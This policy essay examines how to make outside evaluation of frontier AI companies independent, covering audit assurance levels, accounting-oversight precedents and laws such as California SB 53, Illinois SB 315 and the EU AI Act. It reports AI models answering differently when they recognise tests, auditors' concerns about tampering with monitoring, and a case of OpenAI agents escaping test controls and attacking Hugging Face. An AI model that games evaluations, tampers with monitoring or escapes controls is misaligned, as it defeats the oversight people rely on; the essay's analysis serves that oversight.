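If the company can still amend the standard, the most important safeguard is to report results under the old version as well as the new one. Readers could then tell whether Anthropic would have failed without its late change to its rule on insider theft. Reporting both takes extra work because somebody has to keep applying the old test. Some old tests no longer work, but the evaluator could confirm that, which is easier than judging the company's motives.

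A flat fee does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable verdict. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing, but this point is a criticism of how such organisations work now. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. AI evaluators may find it hard to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading developers. A levy on all developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would work much like the central pool and random assignment in Gujarat.

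Evaluators need broad access because a true verdict about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may relax a filter the week after the test, or secure its public interface but not adequately protect its stored weights. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as is established practice in other kinds of auditing.

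Some secrecy about the results is legitimate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to report their uncertainty and limitations but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

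Failing might lead to a delayed release, a fine or the loss of a government contract, but the company must not be able to choose the consequence after seeing the result. A heavier penalty also gives the company more reason to seek a lenient evaluator or a convenient amendment to the standard. Severe penalties could therefore lead to more false passes if legislators introduce them before securing the other conditions.

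### Why one missing condition can spoil the rest

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why four of the requirements in the table are essential. Suppose that half of all developers have seriously breached their standard. The public learns of a breach only if the standard still counts it as one, the evaluator sees the evidence, the evaluator reports it honestly and the company cannot suppress the report. Suppose also that each of these four steps works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, and that evaluators raise no false alarms.

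If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, the public learns of about 66% of breaches (0.9⁴), and a clean report lowers the probability that the developer has committed a breach from 50% to about 26%. If one of the steps works only 10% of the time, the public learns of about 7% of breaches, and a clean report lowers the probability only to 48%. Even perfecting the other three steps would lower it only to 47%. An AI company that grants excellent access but controls publication has therefore given outsiders very little reason to believe a clean report.

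Oversight makes an evaluator more likely to see the evidence and report it honestly, but a verdict can have some value without oversight. People can also believe that a breach occurred without knowing the penalty for it. The penalty matters for a different kind of trust, confidence that the company will fix what the evaluator found.

### Checking a company against its own promises

For now, most evaluators have to work with standards that the companies wrote. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders review the developer's assessment of its model and check whether the conclusions are well supported, for instance by repeating some tests. In a robustness assessment, they test the developer's safety claims with different methods.

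A company has more reason to keep its promises if an outsider will compare them with its conduct, and falsely declaring compliance becomes riskier. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluations to verify or falsify developers' own safety claims. Testing claims this way also rewards precision, because an evaluator can't falsify a vague claim.

Independently checking whether a company kept its promises cannot show that it promised enough. An evaluator could have confirmed that Grok 4.1 Thinking met xAI's limit on lying, but not that the limit was strict enough. The chemical industry's outside auditors had the same problem with a code that set no limit on emissions. Regular audits might even encourage companies to promise less.

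Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. An auditor could then report that a company had kept its promise but that the promise was weak. The company wouldn't have to strengthen the promise, but outsiders would no longer have to judge its quality on their own.

### Four levels of assurance

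An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing a finished model or several years of inspecting a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The auditor trusts much of what the company says at the lower levels, but assumes at the highest level that the company might be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | What it can find | What it could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
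|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in written policies | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | One or more systems, with partial access to their inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
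| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

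Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading developer, since the computing credits for the Hugging Face inquiry alone were worth about $400,000.

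A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. The levels also don't rate the standard, so an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company met a weak standard.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access to models as the public. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. In May 2026, Apollo Research warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon find it hard to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI.

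Some later evaluations were shorter than even AAL-1 provides for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

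METR's access at Anthropic includes internal systems and conversations with staff, which puts it closer to AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model, because METR cannot see how Anthropic designs its models. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, and in January 2026 a programme to accredit them was still only a recommendation.

### What the evaluators asked for

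Six days after Amodei proposed embedded assessors, a group of evaluation organisations published its own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control. Leading AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not make payment depend on the findings.
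- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can make public where they disagree with one another or with employees.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets limited time to request redactions, which may protect only critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
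- Companies do not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue in such cases.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter covers access and publication thoroughly, but does not specify who decides which intellectual property is "critical". It is weaker on the selection of evaluators, because each company would still choose its own. It does not cover what a company must do after a bad finding, or who writes the standard and who can amend it, so a company could meet all five conditions and still raise a capability threshold the day before a release.

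The signatories call their list of conditions incomplete and want such conditions standardised and enforced. They were responding to companies that had offered to share the checking and publishing, but not the power to write or amend the standard. OpenAI's agreements two months later did not fully meet even the listed conditions.

### When accountants stopped inspecting one another

American auditing once had a similar problem. From the late 1970s, firms that audited public companies had to undergo a peer review every three years, but each firm chose its own reviewer, usually another audit firm. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight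 Board (PCAOB) to set the standards for auditing public companies and inspect their auditors, which the profession had previously done itself.

In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) explain how the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) differs from its predecessors. It selects its own inspectors, who no longer work for audit firms, and is funded by a levy on public companies. The profession withdrew funding from an earlier oversight body after a dispute over that body's authority, but cannot do the same to the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and rules.

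Lennox and Pittman's data show why the old system needed reform. Of the 1,982 peer reviews they collected from 1997 to 2007, only 64, or about 3%, reported serious failings. Firms that received such a review were significantly more likely to switch reviewers, which outside selection is meant to prevent.

Even so, they found that clients had learned more from the old peer review reports than from the PCAOB's new ones. In the year after a clean peer review, 17% of audit firms had a net gain in public company clients and 8% had a net loss. After the 64 bad reviews, 6% had a net gain and 27% had a net loss. The PCAOB's reports had no detectable effect on which firms clients chose.

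Lennox and Pittman attribute this to the board withholding two kinds of information that clients had responded to in the peer reviews. The 2002 law keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, and the board gives no overall rating. They conclude that the public knew less about differences between audit firms after the reform.

However, clients' choices show what the public learned, not how well auditors worked. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the work itself. The board must inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some governments did not allow its inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated their profits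 less. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that allowed inspections already had better auditors.

Other studies had similar findings. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection also improved foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) reports results consistent with inspections prompting auditors to correct deficiencies.

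Researchers agree less about peer review. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* used measures such as the likelihood that a client would later have to correct its accounts, and found that the board's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones while peer reviews did not. If so, clients had been reacting to the less reliable source. But Lennox and Pittman cite research, based on an insurer's data, that linked bad peer reviews to overworked staff and risky clients.

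The most plausible reading is that independent inspection improved auditors' work, but clients learned little from its public reports. An AI inspector could likewise make every developer somewhat safer without helping anyone identify the safest. None of these studies isolates the effect of taking standard-setting away from the profession. Lamoreaux's auditors all worked for companies listed in the United States, so they differed in whether they could be inspected, not in who wrote their rules.

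### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reason to fear leaks, but other industries manage the same risk. Before a merger, for example, companies may let a "clean team" examine confidential data and bar its members from decisions in which they could misuse it. AI evaluators can work on the company's premises, using its devices, under agreements that penalise disclosure.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads. Google DeepMind's researchers say that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested software for a similar purpose, though as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use.

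Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. This would protect secrets, but it would do more harm by discouraging other employees from speaking openly. It is better to limit what evaluators publish than what they see, and to let an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. The company should not settle them because, as the PCAOB's experience shows, the information that remains secret may be what outsiders most need.

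### Too few evaluators

NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for particular tasks and that academics could train as auditors. People who recently worked for an AI company could do narrow technical work without leading the audit.

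New evaluators will also need guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for running existing automated tests, mostly tests of what models can do. That should help newcomers get started, but it won't prepare them to investigate a company.

The shortage of qualified evaluators threatens independence as well as quality. If a public body assigned evaluators at random from 30 equally qualified organisations, an evaluator would have a 1 in 30 chance of returning to the same company next time. With three organisations, the chance would be 1 in 3, and the evaluator would have more reason to stay on good terms with the company. Even so, a shortage of evaluators doesn't justify letting the company choose its own.

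### Tests that may not measure the danger

An independent evaluator can't measure what nobody knows how to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied the information the model got about the user. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to notice in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone.

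Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't help anticipate new problems. Both seem right, which suggests supplementing tests with samples of real use.

An independent evaluator can find out much of what the public needs to know without better tests, including whether a company ran the evaluations it promised, whether its monitoring was switched on and whether a manager overruled a warning. Where the danger itself is uncertain, the evaluator has less reason than the developer to hide the uncertainty. The standard can also require the company to treat a threshold as crossed when it is unclear whether it has been, as Anthropic's old policy did.

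If nobody can tell whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, an evaluator can certify only that the company followed a careful procedure. Evaluations can answer some important questions. Mallen, for example, thinks there is already fairly strong evidence that current models do not pursue long-term goals beyond their tasks. But people could easily take a seal of approval to mean that the evaluations had answered all the important questions.

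### Who captures the evaluator

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also expects auditors to find criticism harder once they have befriended the staff. Yet he says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Contact with staff may therefore make auditors both better informed and more lenient. One compromise would be to have some auditors gather evidence on site and colleagues who have never worked there decide the verdict.

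Money and careers create subtler ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes overlapping boards, former AI company staff and shared donors among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He is not neutral, since he dismisses warnings that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but someone who shares those concerns can still want the gaps closed. NPR reports that METR disclosed close personal relationships between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

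Waiting periods between jobs and public registers of financial interests would help keep verifiers independent, but excluding everyone with ties to the industry would exclude most of the experts. Critics said the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had sacrificed expertise for the appearance of independence, even though its inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in accounting practice.

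Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They would make it harder to capture by giving it several sources of funding, drawing many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. A company could still capture such a board, but it would have to influence many more people than when it selects a single evaluator.

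### Standards that lag behind the models

Official standards often take years to change, while AI models can change greatly within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lasting general goals, along with detailed practices that auditors can update quickly. But general goals leave more to interpretation.

Independent bodies are not always slow, however. The accounting board in London hastily loosened its rule in 2008. A sensible rule for AI would let a company tighten its standard immediately but require outside approval to loosen it. If it was unclear whether a change tightened or loosened the standard, as with Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, the change would count as a loosening until an evaluator had reported the model's results under both versions.

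Some rules would still need to be loosened quickly, because a strict rule can turn out to be unworkable, as Anthropic's sixfold safety margin did. The outside body could then grant a public exemption that expires after, say, 90 days unless the body reviews the evidence and makes the change permanent.

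## How current AI laws and proposals divide the four powers

Legislators have begun to take some of the four powers away from AI companies, mostly the power to check and the power to decide what becomes public. They have been slower to take away the power to amend. No law in the table that had taken effect by December 2026 required a leading developer to get permission before changing its own safety thresholds.

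| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can amend it | Who publishes | What failure costs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer; the Attorney General can sue | The developer, if it publishes its reasons | The developer, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An outside auditor that the developer hires | The developer | The developer publishes its framework | An adverse audit | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
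| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state for auditors, the developer for its own framework | An auditor, if the developer chooses to hire one | The state for auditors, the developer for its framework | The auditor reports its findings to the client and its methods to the state | Nothing automatic for the developer; an auditor can lose its status | Signed; the state is preparing the criteria |
| California's November recommendations | The state | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | The state | Open, though state standards would cover transparency | The state could order an emergency shutdown | Recommendations only |
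| EU rules for high-risk systems | EU legislators, with details from European standards bodies | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The same institutions | The provider, mostly through a public database | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Adopted; duties begin in December 2027 |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | EU law and a code set the duties; the provider sets its thresholds | The provider and some outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can investigate | The provider, for its thresholds | The provider, in full to the AI Office and in summary to the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
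| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC for the management system, the company for its goals | A certifier that the company chooses | ISO/IEC for the system, the company for its goals | The company displays the certificate | Loss of the certificate | Voluntary and in use |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal agency, under the June draft | Licensed private verifiers | The agency, under the June draft | Verifiers report to federal overseers | Court orders or penalties, under the June draft | Introduced in July |
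| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, through its conditions | The insurer | The insurer, when the policy is renewed | Nobody in particular | A higher premium or no cover | Proposal |
| White House Accord | Each company | An external auditor | Each company | Undefined | Nothing in law | Signed and voluntary |

### California makes companies keep promises they can rewrite

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these larger developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework.

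The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the protection of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but that approach could presumably be very modest.

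The law mainly adds a penalty. A developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, whereas before 2026 it risked little more than its reputation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company followed its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Before or at each release, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. If staff who work on these risks report violations to the authorities, the company may not punish them.

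If xAI had released its coding model after the law took effect instead of in August 2025, its apparent breach of its own limit on lying by its models might have gone to court. The fine might not have worried xAI much, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. But a company can be fined for several violations, and a judgment that it broke its word could hurt it more than the fine.

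The first public accusation came within six weeks, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group believed OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Before SB 53, OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous sentence in its own framework would have been final. A judge could now reject that reading, but only the Attorney General can sue.

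SB 53 does much less to limit amendment. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to give advance notice, persuade anyone that the justification is good, or report how its latest model would have fared under the old version. The 30 days seem to start when the change is made, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk summary at release, and could not lie in it.

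A developer that releases a model in breach of its framework may therefore have to pay a penalty, while one that first deletes the rule it would have broken only has to publish an explanation. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and the law required only that Anthropic publish the change and its reasons, which it did.

The law could make frameworks weaker. The fine applies only to broken promises, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a company's lawyers have a new reason to prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a number. Nobody has measured whether this has happened. Public pressure encourages companies to be more precise, since a vague framework is also embarrassing.

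California receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with SB 53 as a law that generally requires developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

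### What California's suit against OpenAI rests on

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Only he can enforce SB 53, but the suit relies on older and broader law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims.

One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Part of this claim does depend on what OpenAI had promised. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight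 while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. The state can use any of OpenAI's public statements to support this part of the claim, whether or not they appear in the safety framework.

The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. The claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a company can't avoid it by amending its framework or by never publishing one. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a court will have to weigh the two. In effect, the courts write this standard, but after the event and in very general terms.

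One reason Bonta looked beyond SB 53 may be that its definition of a "critical safety incident" is a poor fit for an attack that injured nobody. The definition covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom's September executive order had already asked experts whether to extend the definition to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

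The civil penalties are small. In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. The order could matter most, because it would be a rule that OpenAI couldn't amend.

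OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident. Much of what the public knows comes from reports that OpenAI published or permitted, so using that candour as evidence in a lawsuit may make the next company less candid. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. If a court agrees, OpenAI's openness afterwards would be an odd reason to excuse it. No court had ruled on either claim when the state filed the suit.

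### Illinois requires an audit, but of what?

Illinois went further than California in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

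Lawyers differ slightly in how they describe what the audit covers. Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine model risks and mitigations, under "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Both descriptions can be true if the auditor checks whether the company assessed the risks and applied the mitigations its framework calls for.

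The Illinois law relies on a framework that the developer writes and updates each year to determine how much danger a model is allowed to pose. The auditing standards mentioned in the law govern how an auditor collects evidence and reaches a conclusion, so they don't give Illinois a public standard for safe models.

An Illinois audit should still be useful because it could reveal that a company skipped its own tests, which outsiders can rarely establish from published documents. An annual audit might also reveal that the company loosened a rule shortly before a release, if the auditor compares each decision with the version in force that day and reports the change. The auditor could not object that the new version was too weak, unless auditors come to treat that as part of their job.

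### California regulates the auditors

California took another approach in September 2026 and regulated AI companies' auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits in California.

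Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says so explicitly. SB 813 does give developers a modest incentive, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

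On the most important questions, audits under AB 1405 would measure a frontier developer against a document it wrote itself rather than a public safety standard. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the relevant law is SB 53, which requires it to comply with its own framework. AB 1405 also requires each audit report to describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards.

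An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had the state develop the standards. It included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that it says removed the commission and the state's role in developing minimum and advanced standards. The amended bill sets out how to decide who is fit to check, but provides no public standard for them to check against. The agency must still convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards.

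An IVO brings some independent judgement. When it applies, it proposes the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, and the agency can take these into account. A developer that hires an IVO may therefore face tests it did not design, although the law attaches no consequence to failing them.

California's rules only partly protect evaluators' independence. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor work, so the state has created a body that oversees evaluators. But an IVO may take money from the company it assesses, as long as it charges market rates and the payment doesn't depend on the result. These conditions don't stop the developer from giving its next contract to another IVO.

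AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the previous 12 months. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that one rule became looser. At first, auditors would have had to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends.

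The public may also learn little about what the reviews find. The auditor gives its report to the client. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, but that report covers its methods, governance and funding, not what it found at each company.

Newsom's executive order moved the agency's deadline for publishing the criteria for IVOs from the start of 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the key work on the register.

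The same order led to recommendations that would change the division of powers much more. A four-person panel advised that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that developers should have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also wanted the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) published the governor's announcement of 18 November.

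CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two more proposals that bear on auditors' independence. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Assigning auditors would relieve that pressure, as it did in Gujarat.

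These are ideas for bills that legislators could introduce starting 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra's statement, as CalMatters quotes it, did not mention state standards, which the industry had just helped remove from SB 813.

### Europe checks products and models differently

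The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two sets of rules that people easily confuse. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the law defines mostly by their use. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit is high-risk regardless of how capable it is. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and places extra duties on providers of the most powerful ones.

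For high-risk systems, the law sets general requirements in areas such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. At the European Commission's request, European standards bodies are turning these into detailed technical standards. A standard becomes harmonised if the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies send experts to help draft these standards, but no company can amend one alone.

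Most providers then assess their own products. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses it, signs a declaration of conformity and registers it in an EU database. The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. A provider of a biometric system may assess it only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

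A provider may generally choose its notified body and pays it, so the examiner may be lenient here too. But the provider cannot change the requirement. It has to repeat the assessment if it substantially changes the product, and a regulator can later test the product against the same published text.

None of this is in operation yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The harmonised standards were behind schedule, and without them companies would have had to prove compliance with general legal language. The delay illustrates how waiting for an independent standard can hold up regulation.

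The EU's rules for general-purpose models are closer in subject to AI companies' frameworks. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. No harmonised standard for these duties exists yet, and most leading developers rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 with input from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the law.

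The code requires a signatory to write a safety framework, define levels of risk and justify which levels it will accept, so the company still sets the thresholds. It can amend them, but it must log what changed and why, and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, compared with 30 days under SB 53. The AI Office gets the unredacted text, whereas the public may get only a summary. The office can also demand more information, evaluate the model and, as a last resort, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market.

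The code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless a company's model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched for qualified evaluators early enough and could not appoint any. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it excuses developers because of a shortage they have little reason to end.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the Commission would have to prove a breach of the law, and a company that gave a plausible argument for loosening its threshold might not have committed one. Europe now has an outside body, the AI Office, that can object to an amendment,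 but it is not yet clear how often it will.

### What an ISO certificate covers

An independent body can already certify a company's handling of AI against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

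The standard requires a company to set goals for its use of AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then looks for evidence that the company does all this. The certificate covers the company's system and does not establish that Claude, or any other model, is safe.

A developer could decide that a model is dangerous only above a very high level of ability. If the developer documents that decision, assigns someone to it and reviews it regularly, an auditor may find nothing wrong. Because the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, the auditor can object to a missing or careless risk assessment more easily than to a lenient one. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same limit.

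ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It supplements the general rules for bodies that certify management systems with requirements such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. This makes it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates to AI companies, but even a competent certifier checks only what ISO/IEC 42001 contains.

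Both documents divide the powers quite well within their subject. ISO and IEC write and amend the standards, other bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the bodies that issue them. There is no standard of the same kind for the dangerous abilities of a frontier model.

### Licensed verifiers in Washington and the states

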